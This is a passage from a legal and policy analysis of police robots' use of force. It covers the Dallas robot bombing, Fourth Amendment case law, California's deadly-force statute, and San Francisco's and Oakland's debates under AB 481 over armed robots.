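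That October, the Texas Attorney General's *OR2016-22655* (2016), a ruling on 98 requests for records, let the city withhold material connected to the pending criminal investigation but rejected part of the privacy claim. The journalist Jacob Silverman had asked for the robot's video, but reported in *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb* (2016) that he received only scanned incident reports. When the grand jury finished in 2018, the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts were still secret, as were the autopsies and 911 calls that the Associated Press and other outlets had requested.

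NBC DFW obtained part of the negotiation recording after the grand jury cleared the officers. In October 2018, WFAA asked for the entire investigative file. The city resisted, and the attorney general sided with the station, but the police still released little of it for more than a year. After WFAA complained, they released thousands of photographs and dozens of hours of body-camera and dashboard video in the first half of 2021.

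WFAA doesn't list the robot's video, the ballistic reports or a full negotiation transcript among that material, and there is no report of their release since. Investigators collected 118 shell casings from the hallway, but the published count doesn't show who fired the rounds or when. A timestamped transcript, together with the ballistic reports, could show how long before the explosion Johnson last fired at anyone.

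## The constitutional test for force, applied to robots

The timing of Johnson's last shot matters because American courts judge police force by the facts officers knew when they used it. The test comes from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. People injured by police, and the families of those killed, can sue for damages under the amendment. The Supreme Court developed the test in cases about guns, cars and rough handling, and has never ruled on force by robot. In such a case, a court would ask whether police had seized the person and, if so, whether the seizure was reasonable.

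### When a robot seizes someone

In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police chased a stolen car for about 20 miles. According to the driver's heirs, police then put an 18-wheel truck across both lanes of the highway, behind a curve, and pointed a police car's headlights at him so that he couldn't see the truck. He hit it and died. The Supreme Court held that police seize a person when they end his freedom of movement "through means intentionally applied." The roadblock met that test because police had put it there to stop him and it did.

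The Dallas charge easily meets that definition, and so does a robot that an operator drives onto a man to hold him down. The operator doesn't have to intend all the harm he does. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that otherwise police would not have seized a man they shot in the heart while aiming at his leg. An operator who means to nudge someone against a wall but crushes his ribs has also seized him.

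Scalia distinguished accidents, such as a parked, empty police car that slips its brake and pins a passerby against a wall. He wrote that the passerby could probably sue for an ordinary civil wrong but not for a Fourth Amendment violation. The same presumably applies to a bomb-disposal robot that malfunctions and rolls onto someone. Four justices agreed that the roadblock was a seizure but objected to this part of the opinion, because nobody disputed that police had meant the roadblock to stop the driver.

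A lost radio link is harder to classify. If the link fails while the robot is pinning a man, the operator still deliberately put the robot on top of him. A court should therefore treat the pinning as a seizure and consider the failure when deciding whether anyone acted unreasonably.

Police may also aim a charge at a building rather than at the person inside. In Hiram, the charge only removed a door, and officers' bullets stopped Rickabaugh. In Dixmont, police planned to bring down a wall, but the whole house fell on Grendell. They could argue that they never meant to stop him that way, but they set off the charge to end a standoff with him, and in *Brower* the Supreme Court warned against drawing "too fine a line" about what officials intended.

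### When a seizure is reasonable

The rule on deadly force comes from the Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). One night in 1974, a Memphis officer answering a burglary call saw 15-year-old Edward Garner run across the backyard. The officer, "reasonably sure" that Garner was unarmed, told him to halt, then shot him in the back of the head as he climbed a fence. Garner had taken ten dollars and a purse. A Tennessee statute allowed officers to use all necessary means to arrest anyone who fled. The Court held that applying it to a suspect like Garner was unconstitutional.

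Under *Garner*, police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if it is necessary to prevent his escape and they have probable cause (solid factual grounds) to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to officers or others. They may infer the threat from a violent crime he has committed, and they must warn him where feasible.

Four years later, in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Court set one standard for all force that police use in arrests and stops, deadly or not. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, had gone into a convenience store for orange juice but hurried out because the line was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers handcuffed him, ignored his friend's explanation and threw him headfirst into a police car. His injuries included a broken foot. Under the opinion (reproduced by FindLaw), courts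 must ask whether the officers' actions were "objectively reasonable" given the facts they faced, whatever their motives. Courts must judge this from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight.

The Court listed three factors in *Graham*: how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was actively resisting or trying to escape. FLETC's *Part II*, from the federal police training centers, compares them to a checklist of possible justifications and notes that it is incomplete. The Ninth Circuit's *Particular Rights Fourth Amendment Unreasonable Seizure of Person Excessive Force*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, adds some that matter more for robots: how much time the officers had to decide what force they needed, and any effort they made to limit that force.

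In a robot case, it isn't obvious who the officer on the scene is. Brown approved the Dallas charge from a car, while Borchardt was in the building watching the robot's video. A court would probably have to look at what each man knew when he acted. An operator who sees a suspect drop his rifle can't safely rely on an order that a commander gave two minutes earlier, when the suspect was still holding it.

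Danger to people other than the officer also counts. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a deputy had ended a car chase of nearly ten miles by ramming the fleeing driver off the road. The Supreme Court weighed the high likelihood that this would kill or seriously injure the driver against the threat he posed to others, considering how many lives were at risk and who was to blame for the danger, and found the ramming reasonable. The Christian Science Monitor's *High court* quotes Scalia's statement that the driver threatened any pedestrians "who might have been present." Police can therefore rely on a danger to people they can't identify, although a man in a sealed building threatens far fewer such people than a man speeding along public roads.

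### What *Barnes* adds

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court ended some federal courts' practice of looking only at the moment when an officer perceived the threat that made him shoot. In April 2016, an officer near Houston stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, the officer jumped onto the doorsill and, two seconds later, fired into the car without being able to see inside, killing Barnes. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, asked only whether the officer was in danger during those two seconds. Weil, a law firm that filed a brief on the Barnes side, says in its article *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Fifth Circuit’s “Moment of the Threat” Doctrine* that appeals courts in three other regions used the same test.

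The Dallas killing took place ten weeks later in the same circuit, so a federal court hearing a lawsuit over it at the time would have had to use that test. The test would have fit poorly because judges had designed it for an officer who shoots in response to a sudden threat. The Dallas team spent a good part of the night choosing, building and delivering a bomb, so it's hard to say which moment the court should have examined.

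All nine justices rejected the test and held that a court must consider everything relevant that led up to the use of force, though the moment itself will often matter most. The earlier events can help either side. The Court's example was *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), in which an officer shot a driver whose car had almost come to a stop. The Court had found that shooting justified partly because the driver had just led police on a chase at speeds that sometimes exceeded 100 miles per hour and was still trying to get away.

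On the Dallas facts, the five killings, the later gunfire and the bomb threats would help the police. The four hours of talks, the time police had to fetch gas masks, and Hertel's remark that the team had Johnson contained would help Johnson's side. The bomb-making equipment at Johnson's home would not count, because the test covers only what officers knew at the time and police found the equipment afterwards.

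*Barnes* matters more for robots than for many police shootings because police make so many of their decisions about a robot early. They choose where officers stand, whether to bring in gas or an explosive, and whether to warn the suspect. A court can now examine all of these decisions. But the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether officers are at fault for a danger they helped to create.

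The Hiram shooting shows why that gap matters. Police blew the door off, Rickabaugh later came to the doorway and fired at the robot, and within about a minute two officers killed him. A court using the old test would have considered only that last minute. Under *Barnes*, it could also consider the 72 voicemails, his mother's account of his illness and the explosive charge, all of which bear on how a reasonable officer would have understood a man shooting at a robot. The justices left open whether a court could hold the use of the charge against the police because it gave him a place to shoot from.

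In a separate opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh and three colleagues stressed how few good options an officer has when a driver pulls away. The officer can let the driver go, give chase, shoot at the tires or grab the car, and has a few seconds to choose. The Court has long given officers leeway for such split-second decisions. Commanders who have spent hours planning with a robot have a weaker claim to that leeway, unless the suspect does something sudden.

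### California's necessity rule

States can be stricter than the Constitution. Since 2020, section 835a of California's Penal Code has allowed an officer to use deadly force only when he reasonably believes it is necessary to defend someone against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to catch a person fleeing after a felony that caused or threatened such harm. In the second case, the officer must also reasonably believe that the person will kill or seriously injure someone unless caught immediately.

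Under the statute, a threat is "imminent" only if the person appears to have the ability, opportunity and intention to cause death or serious injury immediately. Fear of future harm is not enough, however strong the fear or likely the harm. Officers must use other resources and techniques when these are reasonably safe and feasible, and they may not use deadly force on someone who endangers only himself.

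A robot can therefore limit what California police may do, even without a rule about robots. Looking around a corner, carrying in a phone or delivering gas may be too dangerous for an officer but safe with a machine, and once an alternative is safe and feasible, police have to consider it before they kill. The federal test does not require this, although a court may consider alternatives.

Under the statute, courts must also consider how officers behaved before they used deadly force, so California has at least partly answered the question that *Barnes* left open. According to the Indio Police Department's manual, an officer who uses reasonable force doesn't lose his right to self-defense under the statute by declining to retreat, but "retreat" does not include tactical repositioning or other ways of calming a situation. A California court could therefore fairly ask why police stayed behind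 drywall if there was a concrete stairwell nearby.

Section 835a is state law and doesn't change the Fourth Amendment, so a California officer who violated the statute by killing someone could still defeat a federal lawsuit over the killing.

### The argument from absent danger

The law often lets police use force because a suspect endangers an officer. When police send a robot, the suspect can't hurt the officer controlling it. So it seems that police may not lawfully use as much force through a robot as an officer in the same room could.

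Soon after the Dallas killing, Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told HuffPost that the law on police force "assumes human decision-making about immediate human threats." She asked what reasonable force would look like when police are far from the suspect. Her remarks appear in *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*, posted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

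In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh (2016) went further and asked whether the law should allow robots to use force in fewer circumstances than it allows people. She wrote that courts defer to officers partly because people make mistakes under stress. Courts also take the perspective of officers who fear for their lives, and have accepted such fears even when they were mistaken, but machines feel no fear. Joh argued that if courts treat robots merely as property, a robot should not be allowed to defend itself against a human attacker. As a compromise, she considered letting a robot use proportionate nonlethal force to avoid destruction if a person approved it.

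Joh was mainly interested in future robots that make their own decisions, but her point about fear also applies, less strongly, to remote-controlled ones. An operator behind an armored truck can still fear for his colleagues and may be under a lot of stress, but he can't reasonably say that he thought he was about to die.

Isaacs and colleagues apply the idea to remotely operated robots by distinguishing rules that restrain police from rules that give them powers. A restraint such as the requirement of a warrant to search a home protects people from a harm that is just as bad when a robot does it, so it should usually apply to robots unchanged. Many powers exist because police work is dangerous and officers have to decide quickly. For example, an officer may pat down a suspect for weapons to protect himself, but an operator half a block away doesn't need that protection. By the same reasoning,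 the operator needs less latitude to use force.

Courts also defer to police because they assume that officers have special skills. Joh (2019) argues in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* that automation would undermine this assumption. A remote operator probably keeps most of his skills but can use fewer of them when he has only a narrow video picture.

The opinion in *Garner* also gives the argument some support. Tennessee had relied on an old common-law rule that let officers kill a fleeing felon if they couldn't otherwise catch him. The Court replied that the rule dated from a time when officers could kill almost only in hand-to-hand struggles that endangered their own lives. Once officers carried handguns, they could kill from a distance, and the rule became much harsher in practice. The Court gave this as one reason not to read the rule into the Constitution.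 Robots extend the distance further, and a lawyer for someone injured by a police robot would want to quote the passage, though it is about fleeing suspects and doesn't establish a general principle about distance.

The argument is strongest when the situation is ambiguous. Suppose a man reaches into his coat. An officer standing in front of him may have to decide at once whether he is drawing a gun. A robot's operator can wait to find out, because the police risk losing only the robot. It would therefore be much harder to justify the operator shooting the man before anyone knows.

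Sending a robot instead of officers doesn't remove the danger to bystanders, which is the most obvious reason deadly force may still be justified. *Garner* allows deadly force against a threat to "others," and the ramming in *Scott* was lawful largely because of the danger to other people. If a gunman is firing from a window into a street, the legal justification for force is the same whether officers or robots are nearest to him.

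Police can also reply that officers have to go in eventually. A bomb-disposal robot can't handcuff anyone, so somebody will have to face a man who refuses to come out. That is fair, but the danger to those officers hasn't arisen yet, and the police largely control when it will. They can send the robot in again, use gas or wait until the man falls asleep. If waiting is safe, the risk of a later entry is a poor reason for killing him now. The reason is stronger if he is about to break out or if someone inside needs a doctor.

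Federal courts don't require police to choose the least harmful means. In *Scott v. Henrich* (1994), for instance, the Ninth Circuit held that officers need only act within the range of reasonable conduct. Police who could reasonably have used either gas or a Taser don't break the law just by picking the one that hurts more. But deadly force is a reasonable option only when somebody is in enough danger. If the robot has removed the only danger, police can't justify deadly force by arguing that they don't have to use the least harmful means.

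The argument therefore affects deadly force far more than lesser force. Officers may use some force against a suspect simply because he is resisting arrest for a serious crime, even if he threatens no one, so police who send in gas by robot may be acting lawfully when no officer is in danger.

If courts accepted the argument, some police might have a reason not to use an available robot. An officer who enters in person puts himself in danger and may then shoot to protect himself. It would be perverse if police gained more freedom to kill by taking needless risks. A court could prevent this by holding the unnecessary entry against them, but in federal cases that again depends on the question left open in *Barnes*.

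### The Philadelphia bombing

The closest American precedent for the Dallas charge occurred in Philadelphia on May 13, 1985, when police tried to arrest members of MOVE, a Black liberation group, at a row house on Osage Avenue. After a gun battle and hours of stalemate, an officer in a helicopter dropped explosives on the roof to destroy a bunker there. The house caught fire, and city officials let it burn. Eleven people died, including five children, and the fire destroyed 61 homes.

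In *In re City of Philadelphia Litigation* (1995), a divided federal appeals court ruled that qualified immunity, a defense for individual officials, protected the city's leaders from the federal claims, but it let claims against the city go to trial. In 1996, a jury found that the city had used excessive force and awarded $1.5 million to Ramona Africa, the only adult survivor, and relatives of two of those who died.

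A jury can thus find that police used explosives unconstitutionally even after a gun battle with the people inside. The verdict offers less guidance on a smaller explosive charge, because the case was far worse than Dallas. There were children in the house, and officials chose to let the fire burn. The verdict also doesn't bind other courts. But the Philadelphia police were in a similar position to the Dallas team when they turned to explosives. Both faced armed people behind good cover after hours without a surrender.

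### Three versions of one standoff

Suppose a man has murdered five police officers, still has his rifle and refuses to surrender. Police have a robot with a pound of explosive on its arm. Whether they may use the robot against him depends largely on whom he could still harm.

In Dallas, the suspect had committed about the most serious crime there is, and he was resisting with a gun. The dispute is about whether the threat was immediate. His rifle rounds could pass through the drywall, he had exchanged fire with the officers several times, and he said he had planted bombs. A federal court would probably side with the police, and Wanebo reached the same conclusion.

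The case would be closer under section 835a. Johnson had the ability and the intention to kill, and the drywall arguably gave him the opportunity. But a threat is imminent under the statute only if police must confront it instantly, and Brown approved the charge perhaps half an hour or more before it went off. The police would have a good answer to this if Johnson had fired just before the robot went in, but a much weaker one if he had been quiet for an hour.

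In a different scenario, the same man is alone in a warehouse with concrete walls. Officers have searched the rest of the building, cleared the streets and taken cover where he can't hit them. He hasn't mentioned bombs. He is just as guilty and stubborn, but he can't kill anyone unless somebody walks in or he breaks out.

Here the charge would probably be unconstitutional. Police could cite the passage in *Garner* about violent criminals, but it allows deadly force only to prevent an escape, and the suspect isn't escaping. In a footnote, the Supreme Court added that nobody would argue for deadly force if police were sure of arresting a suspect later. In the warehouse, police are nearly sure of arresting him, though it may take all night. They could argue that containment is never perfect, and a court would consider this, but they would need evidence that it was failing. California law would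 forbid the charge even more clearly, because he has no opportunity to hurt anyone. Police could probably use gas under either test. If he then came out shooting, he would be an imminent threat again, and officers could shoot back.

In the last version, he is holding three hostages and threatening to kill them. The argument that no one is in danger no longer applies, because the hostages are in the room even if the officers aren't. Both the Constitution and section 835a would allow deadly force if police reasonably believed that he was about to carry out the threat.

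Even if police may use deadly force against a captor, using an explosive to do it may still be unreasonable. A sniper can aim at one man, but a pound of C-4 in a closed room may kill everyone in it. Under *Scott*, a court would consider the hostages' lives and that they did nothing to cause the danger. Under *Brower*, a hostage who died in the blast might not count as seized, since police meant to stop only the captor, and the family might then have no Fourth Amendment claim. The robot would be more useful for carrying in a phone or showing a sniper team where everyone is.

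### Warnings and the chance to surrender

*Garner* requires a warning before deadly force where feasible, and section 835a requires reasonable efforts to give one unless the person evidently already knows that police may use deadly force. In *Barnes*, the Supreme Court also mentioned warnings among the officer's actions that can affect whether force was reasonable.

A robot makes it easier to warn someone because its operator can speak through a loudspeaker from behind cover, without giving away his position as an officer shouting from a doorway would. Officers in Greensboro did this when they talked to their suspect over the robot's audio link. Police who have a working speaker and no immediate emergency will find it hard to explain why a warning wasn't feasible.

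In Dallas, police did the opposite and told Johnson that the robot was carrying a phone. This was understandable, because he might have shot the robot or charged at the officers if he had known about the bomb. But they could have warned him that they would use deadly force without saying how or when. Gordon could have given such a warning at any point in four hours of conversation. The published accounts don't settle whether he did, and police could argue that Johnson, who expected to die, didn't need to be told. But a general warning would have had little downside, and it would have given him a last chance to change his mind. When there are hostages in the room, even a general warning can be dangerous, and police might reasonably stay silent.

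The person also needs time and a way to comply. He has to understand the orders given through the robot, and the operator has to be able to see him comply through a video feed that is delayed and shows a narrow view. Gas may have blinded him. If he is wounded, he may be unable to raise his hands, and an operator could mistake that for refusal.

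## San Francisco and Oakland: when elected officials must approve the policy

Judges usually assess police force after it has hurt someone, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), or AB 481, also requires elected officials to decide beforehand what local police may do with a robot. David Chiu, who later became San Francisco's city attorney, wrote the bill as a state assemblyman. In 2022 the law led Oakland and San Francisco to debate in public whether police robots may kill people, a question that Dallas police had decided among themselves in one night.

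### How AB 481 works

AB 481 covers "military equipment," including equipment that didn't come from the military. Its list includes remotely piloted ground and air vehicles, armed or unarmed, as well as explosive breaching tools, tear gas and weaponized vehicles of any kind. San Francisco police therefore needed approval for their robots. They said that none came from military surplus, though they had bought some with federal grants, according to Fortune (2022).

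To get approval, a department writes a use policy that describes each type of equipment, its cost, what police may use it for, the training they need and how someone will check that they follow the policy. The department must post the policy online at least 30 days before a public hearing. The governing body, usually a city council or county board of supervisors, then votes on it as an ordinance in an open meeting. It may approve the policy only if it finds that the equipment is necessary because no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy will protect the public's welfare and civil rights.

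Every year afterwards, police must report how they used each type of equipment, what complaints they received and whether anyone broke the rules. They must also hold a public meeting, and the governing body must vote on whether to renew its approval. For equipment that police already owned, the law required departments to start the process by May 1, 2022. If the governing body didn't approve a policy within 180 days of receiving it, police had to stop using the equipment until it approved one.

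State agencies such as the Highway Patrol must write and publish a policy, but they don't need outside approval or have to file an annual report, according to the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2024-DLE-13* (2024).

The most important clause for robots requires police to get new approval before using equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved." If a city has approved a robot only for inspecting suspicious packages, police can't lawfully turn it into a weapon during a standoff. Borchardt's argument in Dallas, that the general orders allowed any available weapon, would therefore be much weaker in California.

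But the clause is only as strict as the list of approved uses, and police write the first draft of that list. A policy that allows robots in "critical incidents" could allow them in many situations. Jennifer Tu followed these policies across the state for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization that campaigns against police militarization. She told Mission Local (2022), a San Francisco news site, that as she understood it, most departments hadn't mentioned robots, and she suspected most policies left room for robots to use force.

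### Oakland's shotgun attachment

Oakland faced the question first, in September 2022, when a subcommittee of the city's Police Commission, a civilian oversight body, discussed an attachment for bomb-disposal robots called a PAN disruptor. It uses a blank shotgun shell to blast pressurized water at a suspected bomb. Lieutenant Omar Daza-Quiroz told the subcommittee that "physically, a live round can go in," according to *Calif. PD Looks at Using Robots Armed with Shotgun Rounds*. He asked what police should do if officers couldn't reach an active shooter fortified inside a house.

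Tu, who sat on the subcommittee, asked whether the policy could prohibit live ammunition on the robot. "I don't want to add a prohibited use," Daza-Quiroz replied, according to an Intercept article reprinted in the AI Incident Database. Police wanted to keep the option for emergencies but did not know whether it would work, because the department had never tried loading a live round for fear of breaking the $3,000 attachment.

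NBC Philadelphia's *Robots With Shotguns?* reports that one commission member said a robot with a shotgun "may be our only hope" in some situation. But a commissioner also remarked that it was much easier to shoot someone with an ordinary rifle, according to KTVU's *Oakland police no longer considering getting robots armed with shotguns*. This is a good practical objection unless nobody can get a rifle into position.

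After The Intercept's report, the department announced that it "no longer wanted to explore that particular option." It attributed the decision to discussions with the chief and his executive team. EFF (2022) attributes it to public outrage, which is more convincing because, as EFF notes, the plan lasted less than a week. Police dropped the idea before the city council voted on the policy.

Oakland police told Mission Local that they hoped to pursue arming robots with lethal rounds later, and Daza-Quiroz said only that they wouldn't do so "anytime soon." They could still put pepper spray on a robot, according to Futurism's *Thanks, but No Thanks*.

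### The San Francisco drafts

San Francisco's police had 17 ground robots in 2022, of which 12 worked. People controlled all of them remotely, and police had never attacked anyone with one. The department's first draft policy did not mention force by robots. If the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, had approved that draft, only the department's general force rules would have limited how police used force with robots.

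Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who chaired the board's Rules Committee, noticed that the draft had no rule on robots using force and added a sentence: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." This was the strictest wording in the published drafts. It would have prohibited using a robot to detonate an explosive charge against someone, release gas at him, or pin him under the machine.

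A week later, police crossed it out. Their replacement allowed robots as a deadly force option only when the risk of loss of life to the public or officers was imminent and would "outweigh any other force option available to SFPD." A risk can't outweigh an option, so police presumably meant that the robot had to be better than the alternatives. That is a weaker condition than requiring the robot to be the only option that would work.

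The new sentence would probably have allowed the Dallas charge, as long as the threat was imminent. It added little to section 835a, California's existing rule on deadly force, though it was slightly stricter because it didn't separately allow police to kill a fleeing felon. It covered only deadly force, so the general rules would still have allowed police to use a robot to gas or ram someone.

Peskin accepted the change and told Mission Local that police had persuaded him "there could be scenarios where deployment of lethal force was the only option." On November 14, his committee recommended the policy 3 to 0. According to its *Rules Committee Meeting Minutes* (2022), it had taken up the measure at six meetings since July, most with only a few public speakers.

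Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022) reports that the full board debated the robots for more than two hours on November 29. The *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2022) for that day record the votes. Supervisor Hillary Ronen proposed changes to the policy, and Peskin seconded her motion but withdrew his support before the vote. The motion failed 5–6.

Peskin then offered two amendments. The first, which passed 9–2, replaced the clause about outweighing other options. Police could now use a robot to kill if they had tried other force or de-escalation without success, or if they had evaluated those alternatives and concluded that they would "not be able to subdue the threat." The word "or" let officers use the robot without trying the alternatives if they judged that nothing else would work, although the public broadcaster KQED reported that they would have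 to try them first.

The second amendment, which passed unanimously, let only the chief, the assistant chief of operations and the deputy chief of special operations authorize deadly force by robot. The board then approved the whole ordinance 8–3, with Ronen, Dean Preston and Shamann Walton opposed.

Neither amendment would have changed much in Dallas, where the SWAT team had considered alternatives and Chief Brown approved the bomb himself. The amendments would usefully have stopped a San Francisco lieutenant from making the decision alone. But San Francisco's chief might be as far from the scene as Brown was, and the policy didn't require the chief to watch the robot's video or check that the facts hadn't changed.

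### The arguments

Two days after the vote, the San Francisco Police Department set out its case in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The department said it had no plans to put guns on robots. In extreme circumstances, a robot might carry an explosive charge to breach a structure with a violent or armed person inside and "incapacitate or disorient" that person. The department acknowledged that the charge could kill. Chief William Scott called the robots a last resort and said that mass violence was becoming more common.

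The best argument for the policy is that a city can't foresee every attack, and a total ban might leave police watching people die when they had a tool that could stop the attack. Police had an actual example in Dallas. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, supporters also argued that sending a robot could reduce deadly force because officers often kill out of fear for their own lives.

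That second argument is a good reason to send a robot, but an unarmed robot keeps officers out of danger just as well. The case for arming it with an explosive therefore has to rest on danger to other people, such as a crowd within range of a gunman.

Police cited the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, in which a gunman fired from a hotel room into a concert crowd. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, which draws on the American Friends Service Committee's campaign, questioning made clear that lethal robots would not have been a safe or effective response. This seems right, because the gunman fired for about ten minutes, whereas the Dallas team needed hours to plan, build and deliver its charge. A robot would be more useful against a barricaded gunman, but police would face the same dispute as in Dallas about whether the threat was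 still imminent.

Mayor London Breed told KQED that the robots were "not trained to shoot people" and that there was a lot of misinformation. She had a point about guns, since some critics pictured armed robots patrolling the streets. But opponents who said the policy would let police kill people with robots were right.

EFF focused on the policy's wording, which let police use robots for "criminal apprehensions," for executing warrants and in "exigent circumstances." Police could therefore bring an armed robot to any arrest or search. EFF conceded that they could kill with it only when a death was imminent, but argued that courts often fail to enforce that standard. It also warned of mission creep, the tendency of police to use special equipment for increasingly ordinary work. Its examples involved surveillance drones, so they are weak evidence about police use of explosives. The two explosive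 charges that Maine's state police placed by robot are better evidence.

The ACLU article criticizes the safeguard that the board had accepted unanimously, arguing that naming the officials who may approve a killing determines who in the department has the power but does little to limit when they may use it. It also reports that San Francisco police were 9.7 times as likely to kill Black people as white people between 2013 and 2021, and argues that distance would make killing easier.

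Perhaps the simplest objection is that police couldn't say what they needed the power for. A police spokesman told Mission Local that the department had no "specific plan in place" for using deadly force by robot. AB 481 allows a governing body to approve equipment only if no reasonable alternative exists, and it's hard to compare alternatives when there is no plan to compare them to. Police could correctly answer that emergencies are unpredictable, but that argument would justify almost any weapon.

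Both sides claimed public support. In his statement, Scott thanked the people of San Francisco for their "overwhelming support," but he cited no poll, and his evidence was the board's vote. The protests that followed showed that many people objected strongly, but not what most residents thought.

### The reversal

San Francisco ordinances need two votes at separate meetings, and the second is usually a formality. This time, the week between votes gave opponents time to organize. On December 5, several supervisors joined dozens of protesters outside City Hall, according to Newser (2022). Wealth and Disparities in the Black Community, a local group that had worked on police violence for six years, wrote to the board that it had learned of the first vote only days beforehand (letter quoted in KQED's *In Reversal, SF Temporarily Bans Police From Using Robots to Kill*).

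Accounts of the December 6 vote differ. The Associated Press reported that the board voted unanimously to ban deadly force by robots, in stories published by Fortune as *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) and by OPB as *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). The ACLU and the organizers of the protest said the vote was 8–3.

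The *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2022) for December 6 show that the amendment banning deadly force passed 8–3, with Matt Dorsey, Rafael Mandelman and Catherine Stefani opposed. All eleven supervisors then voted for the ordinance as amended.

The ban also took two attempts. Peskin's first motion passed 6–5, but according to the minutes, it only deleted his amendments from the week before, which would have restored the police's earlier wording about outweighing other options. Ronen and Walton, who both opposed killing by robot, voted against the motion. The board unanimously canceled that vote, and Peskin moved a new version that deleted the amendments and added the ban.

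The three dissenters still had a practical reason to vote for the ordinance, because it also authorized the department's armored vehicle, flashbangs and other covered equipment. The Rules Committee had received the file on May 24. If AB 481's 180 days ran from then, they had expired on November 20, and sending the whole ordinance back to committee would have left police without authority to use any of this equipment. The board gave its final approval on December 13 by a vote of 10–1, with only Dorsey, a former police spokesman, voting no, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022).

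Five supervisors had switched sides: Peskin, Connie Chan, Gordon Mar, Myrna Melgar and Ahsha Safai. Mar said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). But Chan, Mar and Melgar had voted for Ronen's failed amendment on November 29. The minutes don't give its wording, but it probably would have restricted robots further, which would mean these three already had doubts. The protests may have done less to change their minds than to persuade them that a ban could pass.

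### The policy in 2026

Before the vote on December 6, Peskin had the ordinance duplicated so the board could return to the question. The board narrowed the copy to unmanned vehicles and sent it to the Rules Committee, 11–0. Nothing seems to have come of it. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, as posted in 2026, still contains the sentence from December 2022: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The news site 48 Hills was therefore wrong to report in *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* (2024) that police still had the right to use robots that can kill.

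The ban is much narrower than Peskin's original sentence. It doesn't mention lesser force, and the policy still allows robots for "criminal apprehensions" and for executing warrants. San Francisco police could plausibly claim authority to gas and pin someone with a robot, as police did in Lubbock, if they followed their general force rules and the pinning didn't amount to deadly force.

Police could argue that the ban doesn't cover every explosive charge. In its December 2022 statement, the department classified such a charge as "intermediate" force, and as a higher category only if it caused serious injury or death. By that logic, a charge meant to disorient someone isn't a deadly force option until it kills him. The argument is weak, because police had admitted that the charge could be lethal and the supervisors adopted the ban in response to the proposal to use such charges. But the board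 could have ruled out this argument by naming explosives or by keeping Peskin's first sentence.

In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which let police use drones in vehicle pursuits and criminal investigations. That September, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors approved a drone policy by 9 votes to 2 (*Ordinance No. 233-24*, 2024). Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Proposed Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy*, drones may not carry "weapons of any kind" and "shall not be a force option." Police therefore may not use a drone to spray someone with pepper gel, but no equally clear rule stops them from using a ground robot to do so.

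The annual reports show how police have used the robots since. In May 2024, Preston complained that police had missed the legal deadline for the first report (48 Hills, *SF cops haven't disclosed the latest in military gear*, 2024). Once released, it showed that police had used ThrowBots, small robots that officers throw into a building to look around, 48 times in 2023. They had used a large bomb-disposal robot twice, once on a suspected explosive and once to make a home safe to enter during a warrant service. The warrant entry is too vague for a supervisor to know what the robot did, which limits its value as a check on force.

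By 2025, police had used ThrowBots only seven times and the other ground robots only in training. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists no injuries, complaints or violations involving these robots. Police had 98 drones by then and flew them about 1,122 times between January and August, so they may have switched to drones for some of the indoor scouting. A police foundation donated the $5.3 million cost of the drone program. AB 481 also applies to donations, so the board had to approve the gift.

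On June 30, 2026, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11–0 to approve the 2025 report and the continued use of the equipment (*Resolution No. 390-26*, 2026). The vote may have been unanimous only because there was little to dispute in a year without reported robot injuries. But the American Friends Service Committee (2025) found that some governing bodies in California approve policies and reports without any comment. San Francisco's Rules Committee did nearly the same in 2022, when it sent the police wording to the full board without dissent. AB 481 guaranteed a public vote, but the supervisors did not look closely at the policy until reporters and protesters pushed them to.

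After the reversal, Matthew Guariglia of EFF argued in a comment published in San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now* that any later compromise would have to be stricter than the first policy, because the starting point was now a ban. He was probably right about the politics of 2022, but a new majority could repeal the ban with an ordinary ordinance. Of the eight supervisors who voted for the ban, only Chan, Melgar and Walton were still on the board in June 2026. Dorsey and Mandelman, who had voted against it, also remained, and the other six members had joined since the vote.

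## Statutes, department manuals and company pledges on arming robots

A statute can bind every police department in a state or in the country, and it is harder to undo than a ban like San Francisco's, which binds only one department. A federal law has banned armed drones since 2018, and several states have passed their own bans. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) is therefore too sweeping when it says many lawmakers and residents are realizing that "there are no laws protecting them" from armed police drones and robots. But the claim is close to true for ground robots, which did the killing, gassing and pinning in the American cases so far.

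The effect of a rule on arming robots depends on which machines it covers, what force it forbids, whom it binds, what exceptions it makes and how it is enforced. A weakness in any one of these can make an otherwise strict rule largely ineffective.

### The federal ban on armed drones

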